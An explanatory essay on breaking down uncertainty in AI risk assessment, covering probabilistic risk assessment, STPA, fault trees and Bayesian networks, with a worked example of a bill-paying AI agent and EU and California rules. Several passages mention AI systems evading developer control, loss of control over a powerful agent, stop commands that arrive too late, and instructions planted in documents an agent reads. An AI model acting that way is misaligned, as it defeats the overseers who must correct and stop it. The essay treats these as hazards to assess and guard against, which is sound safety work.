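# Breaking Down Uncertainty in Risk Assessment When There Is Little Past Data

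## What the assessor must produce, and why past data do not supply it

Risk assessment means judging in advance what harm a technology or activity could do and how likely that harm is. For old technologies, much of this work is counting past cases. A motor insurer with records of several million drivers can forecast next year's collisions quite closely without any theory of why people crash. Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the agencies that oversee them, have no such records for the harms that worry them most. An assessor must still estimate, often before release, how likely a new system is to contribute to, for instance, a billion dollars of damage within a year.

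A few years without an event tell us little about how likely one is. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of such an event at one in a hundred per year and another puts it at one in ten thousand. The chance of three years without an event is about 97 per cent on the first estimate and almost 100 per cent on the second, so three such years would barely help us choose between the estimates. With AI, the three years would not even concern the same system, since developers replace their models faster than that.

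Assessors usually handle this problem by decomposition. They split a hard estimate into several smaller ones, make each of these, and combine the results by a stated rule. Engineers developed this method for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and in the last two years several groups have tried to apply it to AI.

### Three questions

Most of this work rests on a definition of risk that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two analysts of nuclear risk, published in 1981. They held that to describe a risk is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? A full description is then a list of triplets, one for each scenario:

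$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its likelihood and $x_i$ its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a parent document for many product-safety standards, where risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The two definitions are close, but the ISO wording leaves the scenario implicit. This matters little for a familiar product such as a toaster. With a new technology, "what can go wrong?" may be the hardest of the three questions, and a likelihood with no scenario attached is very difficult to check or dispute. "A two per cent risk" is meaningless unless the assessor also says what could happen, how large the harm would be, and by when.

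A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely an event is. It can be based on a frequency when there are many cases; otherwise, it expresses how strongly the evidence supports expecting the event.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. The chance that a thief empties a particular bank account today may be one in a million, but one in two *given* that the thief has the password.

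Decomposition depends on conditional probabilities, because each event in a harmful chain matters only if the earlier ones have occurred.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even for a person who understands the process fully. Someone who has taken the same bus to work for ten years knows that it is late about one morning in ten, but still cannot say whether it will be late tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. A visitor at the same stop has both kinds, because the visitor also does not know whether the bus is late one morning in ten or one in two. Watching the bus for a month would remove much of the visitor's epistemic uncertainty.

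This distinction matters in practice because chance variation evens out over many mornings, while a visitor who believes the wrong rate will misjudge every morning in the same direction. Similarly, if an assessor has a wrong idea of how often safeguards fail and uses it for ten different AI systems, all ten estimates will be off in the same direction, and averaging them will not correct the error.

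Uncertainty about harm from AI is largely epistemic, meaning that more evidence could reduce it. Touzet and colleagues attribute it partly to the missing historical record, to gaps in the analysis of AI risk, and to secrecy, since outside researchers often cannot examine a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. They also attribute it to the way developers build AI. An optimisation procedure fits billions or trillions of weights to data, but it does not produce a blueprint that anyone could use to predict what the model will do. Laboratory tests help, but they are an uncertain guide to behaviour elsewhere. Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to last as long as developers keep building AI this way. The uncertainty may therefore remain when a model is released, even if evidence could in principle reduce it.

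Epistemic uncertainty enters an assessment through its numbers, the structure of its risk model, and the pathways it leaves out. A pathway is a chain of events that leads from some property of the AI system to the harm. For example, criminals might use an AI model to write malicious software, get it into a hospital group's network, and lock the patient records until someone pays.

The most obvious uncertainty is in the numbers. An assessor might estimate that 5 per cent of such break-in attempts succeed, but admit that anything from 1 to 20 per cent would be defensible. This uncertainty is at least easy to show, because the assessor can write down the range instead of the single figure.

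Doubt about structure is harder to see. Suppose the AI company has a filter that blocks requests for malicious code and a monitoring team that looks for misuse, and each misses one attempt in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. If every disguise that gets past the filter also gets past the team, one in ten does. The inputs are correct in both cases, but the answers differ tenfold because they depend on an assumption about whether the safeguards fail together, which checking the inputs would not reveal.

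Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about pathways missing from the assessment. An omitted pathway adds nothing to the total risk estimate, whatever its real probability, so omissions can only lower the estimate. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) distinguish between omitted risks that specialists already understand but the chosen tests miss, and risks that nobody has thought of. A critical review can bring in the first kind. For the second, they recommend leaving "ample buffer" in the result, which is sensible but does not tell the assessor how much to leave.

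### Why AI is harder than reactors or aircraft

Nuclear engineers also lacked a long record of disasters, but pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for their failures to be counted. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts map how these parts connect and combine their failure rates to estimate the probability of an accident that has hardly ever happened. They first did this on a large scale for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Aviation regulators rely on similar reasoning. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US requirement that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. That is less than once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, too rare for anyone to establish the rate by waiting for failures.

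Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an analyst can assess a power grid by diagramming its generators, lines and breakers, but cannot currently divide a modern AI model into working parts with known failure rates. The steps of a decomposition for AI therefore have to be events in the world, such as a criminal obtaining access, a safeguard failing or a victim paying, and many of these events also have little past data.

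An AI model also has no single job. Engineers can set out most of the ways an airliner might fail to carry people between airports, but a single language model may draft contracts and run software for users its developer has never met. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) regard this as the main reason the older methods transfer badly, since classical PRA presupposes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. Misuse adds more failure modes, and what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

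AI models also change while they are being assessed. Developers release new models within months of the old ones, and an existing model gains abilities when someone gives it a new tool or more computing time. Tests therefore go out of date quickly. Wisakanto and colleagues note that models reached human-level scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, within months of its release, after which assessors can learn little from such a test about the upper limit of the models' abilities. Even a new test gives only a lower bound, because a model that shows no dangerous behaviour in testing may still be capable of it if testers did not try the right approach.

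Adversaries also adapt. Unlike a failing valve, a criminal may wait until the backup is under repair. When a defence improves, attackers move to another target or method, so last year's rate of successful attacks reflects last year's defences and may not hold now. Wisakanto and colleagues extend the point to the AI system itself, which might find and exploit weaknesses that its designers never considered. They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. That comparison seems too strong for a chatbot whose weights stay fixed after release, but it is more accurate for an agent, a system that acts over long periods with its own memory and tools.

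Past data are still useful for estimating what attackers achieve with little or no AI. Murray and colleagues do this with sources such as police files, insurance claims and security firms' reports, which cover ordinary cybercrime fairly well. But these sources lack a record of harm directly attributable to AI. Murray and colleagues allow a partial exception for biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years puts some upper limit on how frequent such attacks can be. The data are therefore thinnest on the difference the new system makes, which is what the assessor most needs to know.

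### Who asks for the estimate

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These include AI-assisted cyberattacks, large-scale harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, but providers may use other appropriate means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

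Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code, companies that sign commit to modelling each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" (Measure 3.3) and to estimating the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). The estimates can take many forms, including a probability distribution, a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a one-word score such as "moderate". Signatories must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and judge whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin. That margin must take account of, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, of which there is little record for AI.

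The Code does not define the state of the art in AI risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it is. In one domain, biological risk, the research organisation GovAI found that providers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ (*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*). The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI).

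California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Under the Act, large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models.

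The definition in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
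- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, this specifies how bad the harm must be and, in part, what can go wrong. It describes likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "material" and gives no time period, so an assessor who wants a number has to supply both the number and the period it applies to. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists an exemption for risks from information that is publicly available in substantially the same form. An assessor therefore also has to ask what the model adds to what a determined person could already find.

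What companies have mostly measured so far does not provide what either law requires. Murray and colleagues observe that companies' published safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's *capabilities*, but a capability is only a source of risk. A high score on a hacking test does not show who will use the model, against whom, or how much harm the victims will suffer. The European Code partly accommodates this focus on capabilities, since it uses them to define its tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

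### Two methods for AI

Two recent proposals try to estimate harm from measurements of a system. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment published the first, PRA for AI, in April 2025, and Wisakanto and colleagues describe it. Assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's features, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in wide bands instead of giving exact figures. At every step they break down the uncertainty and record the evidence and assumptions, a practice the designers call "uncertainty management". The designers aim for breadth and accept that any one pathway gets less scrutiny as a result, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI, whose researchers include Murray and colleagues, published a quantitative method in six steps in December 2025.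 The assessor first chooses representative scenarios, then models each using the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success. Next, the assessor estimates the risk without AI and picks key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as benchmark scores that serve as indirect evidence. Experts then estimate how far AI at a given score changes each part of the model (the "uplift"), and the assessor combines the results by simulation. The method is meant to produce claims such as "an X per cent probability of more than Y dollars in annual cyber damages". A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies it to nine cyberattack scenarios. Murray and colleagues concede that the scarcity of recorded AI harm, which made the method necessary, also makes its results hard to check.

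## Stating the harm and searching for ways it could happen

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that pays bills for other businesses. The agent reads invoices and emails, works out what each client owes, and sends the money from the client's bank account. An employee worries that the agent "could lose people a lot of money". Nobody can put a probability on that, because it could describe very different harms. One colleague may be thinking of a $5,000 invoice that the agent pays twice, which is almost certain to happen somewhere, while another may be thinking of a wave of fraud that bankrupts clients.

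The assessor therefore has to turn the worry into a top event with a definite size and time period. The top event is the harmful outcome whose probability the assessor wants to estimate. For the payment agent, the top event is that the agent causes its business clients to lose more than $100 million in total within 12 months of release.

The words "in total" mean that many small losses can together count as the event, whereas California's law counts only the damage from a single incident. "Losses" means money that clients fail to recover. "Causes" covers any payment that the agent wrongly sends or fails to send, including frauds that would also have fooled a human clerk. This makes it fairly easy to check afterwards whether the event happened, but to estimate the risk that the agent *adds*, the assessor must also estimate what the clients would have lost without it.

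The unit is US dollars, which Murray and colleagues also use for cyberattacks. Measuring harm in dollars leaves some of it out. If the agent emails a payroll file to a stranger, the employees may suffer even if the client loses no money, and an assessor who cares about that harm needs a second top event.

The probability of a harm depends on the period considered. A one per cent chance each month comes to about 11 per cent over a year, if the months are independent. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to fix one time frame at the start and to convert any estimate made for a different period to match it.

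They also ask for a record of the deployment, covering the system's design, intended uses, setting and safeguards. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk to approve may run on the same model as one that sends them itself, but the second is more dangerous. Our agent sends most payments without asking anyone, though a finance manager at each client can stop it.

The $100 million threshold narrows the search. Reaching it would take 20 lost payments of $5 million, or 10,000 of $10,000. A single error on an ordinary invoice cannot cause a loss that large, so a pathway to the top event must involve either very large payments or a repeated error.

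### Starting from the system

Traditional probabilistic risk assessment often starts from an initiating event, such as the failure of a pump. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment suggests some equivalents for AI in *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*: a hostile user gets round the model's safeguards, further training changes the model's behaviour, or the model gets an important fact wrong. An assessor still needs a way to find the events that matter for a particular system.

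Wisakanto and colleagues consider a complete list impossible. In PRA for AI, assessors instead sample the possibilities by going through the system's features, or "aspects", in four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do. The payment agent can read documents, plan a month of payments and write emails.
- Domain knowledge is the expertise it has, especially where that could enable harm. The agent knows how companies approve invoices and how banks check transfers, which a fraudster would also like to know.
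- Affordances are the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act. The agent has access to the client's bank account and an inbox that anyone can write to.
- Impact domains are the parts of the world where the harm occurs. Here they include the clients' finances, though suppliers and unpaid employees could suffer as well.

Each category divides into finer levels, ending in individual hazards. The taxonomy's hazards are only examples, and assessors must add their own. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest borrowing from incident collections and catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a list of known hacking techniques.

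Assessors then apply *bottleneck analysis*. They take one aspect, hold the others fixed, and ask what would become possible if that aspect rose to the highest level plausible for this system. For example, suppose the payment agent is no more capable than before, but clients tire of approving payments and raise the limit on what it can pay without approval until it covers everything. The agent then misreads an invoice for five million yen (tens of thousands of dollars) as one for five million dollars, and pays that amount. Twenty such mistakes would reach the threshold. The assessor learns that the approval limit deserves close attention, which a test of the agent's reading accuracy would not have shown.

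The next check separates harms of competence from harms of incompetence. A harm of competence occurs when the system succeeds at something we do not want, such as skilfully splitting a criminal client's stolen money into hundreds of unremarkable transfers. A harm of incompetence occurs when it fails at something we do want, as with the yen invoice. Common measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to produce the larger harms, and they also warn about mixtures of the two. A mixture looks like the most serious risk for the payment agent, which may process thousands of invoices an hour yet be poor at noticing that a supplier's "new bank details" came from a thief. A clerk with the same weakness would probably lose a few payments before anyone noticed, whereas the agent could lose thousands.

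Finally, assessors look for interactions, where two aspects together open a pathway that neither opens alone. Reading email is fairly safe for an agent that cannot edit the list of suppliers' bank accounts, and editing the list is fairly safe for an agent that takes instructions only from the finance manager. An agent that does both may let any stranger with an email address redirect a supplier's money. The number of combinations grows quickly, since twenty aspects make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors go through pairs in the more thorough versions of the assessment, but rely on known or imagined threats for larger groups.

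The designers give no general rule for when to stop. What counts as enough depends on the aspect, the setting and the information available, and assessors must write down why they moved on. This is honest, but it relies heavily on the judgment of people who may be tired or short of money. The designers concede that a deep assessment can cost more than some organisations can afford, and that ready-made categories may anchor assessors to familiar ideas.

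### Starting from the attack

Murray and colleagues call choosing scenarios in PRA for AI "potentially overwhelming". In SaferAI's method, the assessor describes each scenario by who attacks (the actor), whom they attack (the target) and how (the vector), using existing lists where possible. For cyberattacks, the actors fall into five classes drawn up by the research organisation RAND, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. The targets come from official lists of critical industries, and the vectors from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks. Together these give 560 combinations.

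The researchers then cut this number down. They favour combinations that have been common in the past, add a few novel features for variety, and remove implausible combinations, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military target. They also cover the different ways AI could help attackers: by making them more skilled, by letting them attack more often, or by making new kinds of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the choices along the way. The nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore have to represent many possible attacks.

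Murray and colleagues admit that this selection favours "more historically common scenarios". Experts had suggested to them that an AI agent might attack self-driving cars with a new kind of self-spreading software. They defend the bias by arguing that such novel attacks probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of the number of attacks, but it is less convincing for damage, since one novel attack that no defender has prepared for could do more damage than many familiar ones. Their argument is also weaker for longer periods.

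For the payment agent, the grid would quickly produce useful scenarios, such as a criminal gang sending forged invoices to manufacturers or a dishonest employee planting instructions in a document that the agent will read. But it has no obvious place for the yen invoice, because nobody is attacking, so an assessor who used only this grid would omit accidents.

### Looking at control instead of chains

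Both methods produce chains of events. The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that thinking in such chains misses a growing share of accidents. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives instructions based on its model of the system, and feedback keeps that model up to date. An accident can happen because the model is wrong, even though no part has broken.

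The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how an accident can happen without any component failing (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). The spacecraft had to switch off its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The engines, sensors and software had all worked as designed.

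System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe four steps for AI systems. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, showing who instructs whom and what feedback comes back. They then examine each instruction and ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller

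- fails to give it when it is needed;
- gives it when it is not needed;
- gives it at the wrong time;
- keeps it in force for too long or too short a time.

In the last step they work out why each of these might happen.

The finance manager's instruction to stop the payment agent could go wrong in four ways. The manager might never give it, because the only report on the agent's work comes from the agent itself. The manager might give it needlessly on payday. The manager might give it too late, since fraud often shows up only when an unpaid supplier complains, or lift it before anyone has removed the forged bank details. An analyst who started from "the agent makes a mistake" could easily miss all of these, because the agent and the manager may each be doing their job properly and the weakness is in what the manager sees and when.

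Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA on a generic AI company whose own staff use a coding agent. They rejected fault trees and event trees, the usual diagrams for chains of events, because these trace harm to failed parts and need a clear triggering event. They found that a stop command could come too late, either because the company's decision procedure is slow or because the warning is stuck in a queue. With a related method, they described a gradual drift in which exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff delete alerts that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers faces more and more code. Each change is reasonable but weakens control. The study rests on public documents, so it identifies failures that could happen at such a company, not failures that have happened.

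STPA can also lead directly to safeguards. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes using it to find hazards in an agent's work, such as overwriting critical records, and then turning the resulting requirements into rules that software can enforce. For our agent, one rule might forbid payments to any bank account whose details it has just taken from an email.

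According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found every scenario that the traditional methods found, and many more, in all the comparisons made up to 2018. They developed and promote the method, so their claim deserves somewhat less weight. Teikari reviewed STPA and three older methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014 and concluded more mildly that, in some systems, STPA had revealed faults that the others missed. Barrett and colleagues point out that no technique, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard.

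STPA's larger drawback, for an assessor who needs a number, is that it does not supply one. Carlucci and colleagues do not even rank their hazards, saying that this would take operating data that companies do not publish. Leveson and Thomas object on more basic grounds. They argue that calculating the probability of a failure requires assuming that failures are random, which software and human failures are not. This is a good argument against treating a software error like a worn valve. It is much weaker when the probability expresses strength of evidence rather than frequency, because an assessor can give such a probability even to a design flaw that is either there or not. So it seems an assessor could use STPA to discover that the stop command may come too late, and then estimate how likely that is as part of a pathway.

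### Many rough answers or a few detailed ones

SaferAI's method is more detailed than PRA for AI but narrower in scope. The detail is slow to produce. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

Whether to search broadly or model a few pathways in detail depends on the decision. The decision to release the payment agent depends on its total risk, so a careful study of forged invoices helps little if most of the risk comes from other pathways. A broad search is also better for deciding what to test next, or for checking whether a new version has opened a new pathway. But if the company has already decided to release the agent and is considering a 24-hour hold on every payment to a new supplier, it needs to know how often thieves would succeed with and without the hold, and how much they would take. A rough rating of "fraud" doesn't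 provide that information. Murray and colleagues also intend their models to inform release decisions, but this works only if the chosen scenarios fairly represent the ones left out. If there is money for both, it makes sense to search broadly first and then model the worst few pathways in detail.

The broad search has to come first because later work rarely fills a gap in it. People tend not to notice what is missing from a tidy list, and even after a good search, the assessor must still allow for pathways that nobody found.

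Some signs that a search stopped too early are easy to check. If every pathway begins with a criminal, the team has probably not thought about accidents, and if every pathway has already happened to some other company, it has probably not asked what is new about this system. Other warning signs are that the list closely follows the examples supplied with the taxonomy, or that nobody can say why the team moved on from one aspect to the next. A more direct test is to show the list to someone with different experience, such as a bank's fraud investigator. If that person adds two serious pathways in an hour, there are likely to be more. The company could also have two teams search separately. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to find different hazards, but if the two lists have hardly anything in common, both teams should keep looking.

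## Splitting a pathway into steps that can be estimated

After the search, the assessor has a list of pathways but no probability for any of them. The probability that a thief redirects a supplier's payments and the client loses the money is hard to estimate directly, because it depends on the thief's skill, how the agent handles forged emails, the bank's checks and how closely the client is watching. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario should name the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the later events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. Engineers use several kinds of diagram to set this out. A warehouse fire is a simpler first example than the payment agent.

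### Event trees

An event tree starts from one event and works forwards. Suppose a fire starts in a warehouse at night. The tree branches on whether the alarm sounds, and then on whether the sprinklers come on. If the alarm sounds, the fire brigade arrives in time. If the alarm fails but the sprinklers work, the owner loses some stock to water damage. If both fail, the building burns down.

To find the probability of a whole path, the analyst multiplies the conditional probabilities along it. This is the AND rule. Suppose the chance of a fire is 2 per cent a year, the alarm fails in 10 per cent of fires, and the sprinklers fail in 20 per cent of the fires in which the alarm has failed:

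$$P(\text{burns down}) = P(\text{fire}) \times P(\text{alarm fails} \mid \text{fire}) \times P(\text{sprinklers fail} \mid \text{fire, alarm fails})$$

$$= 0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.0004$$

That is one chance in 2,500 per year. The sprinklers fail in 2 per cent of all fires, but in 20 per cent of fires where the alarm has failed, because a cut to their shared power supply can disable both. An assessor who used 2 per cent instead of 20 would get one chance in 25,000, which is ten times too low.

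Adding a condition to a scenario can never make it more probable, since it multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Applying the AND rule therefore also guards against people's tendency to judge a detailed scenario more likely because they find it more coherent, which is described in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

An event tree shows the order of events, where each safeguard acts, and the harmless outcomes as well as the bad one. But it covers only one starting event, so the owner would need another tree for a flood, and it does not show why the alarm failed. Its branches are also usually yes or no, which makes it awkward to represent sprinklers that wet only half the building.

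### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the top event and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with gates. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. For example, the warehouse burns down if a fire starts AND the alarm fails AND the sprinklers fail. The alarm fails if the power is off OR dust has clogged the smoke sensor.

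Suppose the power is off 2 per cent of the time, the sensor is clogged 8 per cent of the time, and the two are unrelated. The alarm works only if neither problem is present, so the OR rule is one minus the product of the chances that each cause is absent:

$$P(\text{alarm fails}) = 1 - P(\text{power on}) \times P(\text{sensor clean})$$

$$= 1 - 0.98 \times 0.92 = 0.098$$

The event tree shows this figure rounded to 10 per cent. If the causes were related, the figure could be anything from 8 per cent (if power cuts happened only when the sensor was already clogged) to 10 per cent (if the two never happened together).

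Fault trees also help find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Once there is a fire, a power cut is enough to lose the building because it disables both safeguards. A clogged sensor causes that loss only if something else also stops the sprinklers. The owner should therefore probably buy a backup power supply before cleaner sensors, even though clogged sensors are four times as common as power cuts.

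Touzet and colleagues note that analysts typically combine the two methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard in it. A *bow-tie* diagram puts both around one critical event, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards on each side. In their AI example, the critical event is people losing effective control over a powerful agent. Adversarial testing goes on the left because it might prevent this, and an international shutdown protocol goes on the right because it might limit the damage.

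A fault tree contains only the causes that the analyst thought of. It also handles timing badly. An alarm that sounds twenty minutes late has not failed in the ordinary sense, but the building may still burn down. Similarly, a stop command may work but reach the payment agent after the money has gone.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of causes. Each node is a variable with a set of possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its states for every combination of states of its "parents", the nodes that point to it. In the warehouse example, arrows run from "power" to both "alarm" and "sprinklers", so the graph shows their shared cause, which was only implicit in the event tree's figure of 20 per cent.

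An analyst can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. The chance that the power is off is 2 per cent at the outset, but it rises to about 20 per cent if the alarm fails, because power cuts account for 0.02 of the 0.098 total probability that the alarm fails. The chance that the sprinklers will fail therefore rises too.

The tables grow quickly. A node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight rows, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Nobody is likely to have observed most of those combinations, so someone must guess the probabilities or make simplifying assumptions.

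A standard Bayesian network also cannot hold a feedback loop, a limit that Jackson and colleagues note in their review of open problems. Suppose that more fraud leads clients to lower the payment agent's spending limits, lower limits reduce fraud, and less fraud leads clients to raise the limits again. The network finds the probability of any complete state of affairs by multiplying the probability of each node given its parents:

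$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

This multiplication works if the nodes can be ordered so that each comes after its parents. A loop has no such order, so the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, if two nodes are each certain to copy the other, the formula gives "both on" and "both off" a probability of 1 each, for a total of 2.

One solution is to make a separate copy of each node for each period, so that January's fraud affects February's limits, which affect March's fraud. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible, but it requires many more estimates and adds to the uncertainty. The alternative is to keep the model static and replace it often.

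### Frequency and damage

The diagrams so far give the probability of an event. The basic risk equation also includes how often someone tries to bring it about and how much damage follows:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might either draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster. Suppose 200 gangs each attack ten hospitals a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is 2,000 attacks × 0.02 × $500,000, or $20 million a year.

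That figure is an average, and very different risks can have the same average. A billion-dollar loss once every fifty years also averages $20 million a year. If the top event is losing more than $100 million in a year, the billion-dollar loss would cause it about one year in fifty, while the steady stream of $500,000 losses would almost never cause it.

Converting a probability per attempt into a probability per year also requires the number of attempts. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 per cent chance of success, the OR rule gives a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent, that at least one succeeds. Real attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts may be much better than the first. Touzet and colleagues point out that treating the attempts as identical understates the risk in that case.

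### The payment agent in four steps

One pathway to the payment agent's top event runs through large transfers. It has four steps:

1. The agent obtains permission to make large transfers without a person's approval.
2. It then issues wrong or manipulated transfers.
3. Automatic checks then miss them.
4. Losses then pass $100 million before people intervene.

With $S_1$ to $S_4$ standing for the steps, the AND rule gives the probability of the pathway:

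$$P(\text{pathway}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2) \times P(S_4 \mid S_1, S_2, S_3)$$

The first step might happen because clients raise the approval limits or an intruder changes the settings. The second could have several causes, including a misread invoice, forged bank details or a faulty software update, so an assessor could use a fault tree to break it down. The fourth depends on how much money leaves per hour and how long it takes someone to notice.

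The third step shows why yes-or-no steps need careful definitions. If the checks stop half of the bad transfers, it is unclear whether to count them as having failed. One solution is to say the step has happened if a substantial run of bad transfers gets through, and to account for the amount in the fourth step.

These steps do not cover every way to lose $100 million. Thousands of small losses could add up to that amount without permission for large transfers, so they belong in a separate pathway.

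### Two other ways to divide the problem

In PRA for AI, Wisakanto and colleagues give a shorter chain as a simplified example:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm occurs} \mid \text{misused})$$

This formula fits the payment agent rather badly. The company built the agent to send money, so its ability to do so is hardly in doubt. The "misused" step covers the thief but not the yen invoice. The "harm occurs" step combines the automatic checks, the people watching and the size of the loss, so estimating it would not help the company choose between better checks and more staff. The formula is more useful when the main unknown is capability, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen.

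Murray and colleagues contrast this formula with their own practice of estimating each step in a sequence. The contrast seems overstated, because PRA for AI also tells assessors to set out the intermediate steps of a pathway and estimate each one. The three factors illustrate the arithmetic, and a real assessment would usually need more.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently. To judge whether AI has crossed a threshold beyond which the risk is intolerable, the paper breaks the threshold into elements, breaks the elements into variables, and makes each variable a node in a Bayesian network. In its sample threshold, AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or so quickly that it transforms the threat. AI companies' own thresholds, by contrast, often depend on undefined words such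 as "meaningful", and treat a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other.

Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The variables include how realistic AI makes the messages, how well it tailors them to individuals, how far it automates the attack, and how many attacks there are. The number of attacks has four states, whose probabilities might depend on the availability of AI tools for attackers and the quality of phishing filters. Evidence for the variables comes from many sources. In one experiment the researchers cite, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in automated AI phishing messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12 per cent for traditional ones. An industry group observed about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000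 five years earlier, but we cannot tell from the rise alone how much AI contributed.

The network's main output is the probability that a threshold has reached a state such as "high" or "intolerable". This is less definite than the probability of losing $100 million in a year, and somebody still has to decide what counts as intolerable. But a network is better suited to finding which new capability would do most to make the risk intolerable. The four payment-agent steps are events in a particular order, whereas most of the phishing variables are conditions that can change together.

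Jackson and colleagues also argue that Bayesian networks cope with scarce data better than fault trees or Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain input. They say such simulations typically need historical data, but Murray and colleagues run theirs on experts' estimates, so this advantage looks doubtful. A network makes shared causes explicit and is easy to update, but it does not need less information, and may need considerably more if its tables are large.

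### How finely to split

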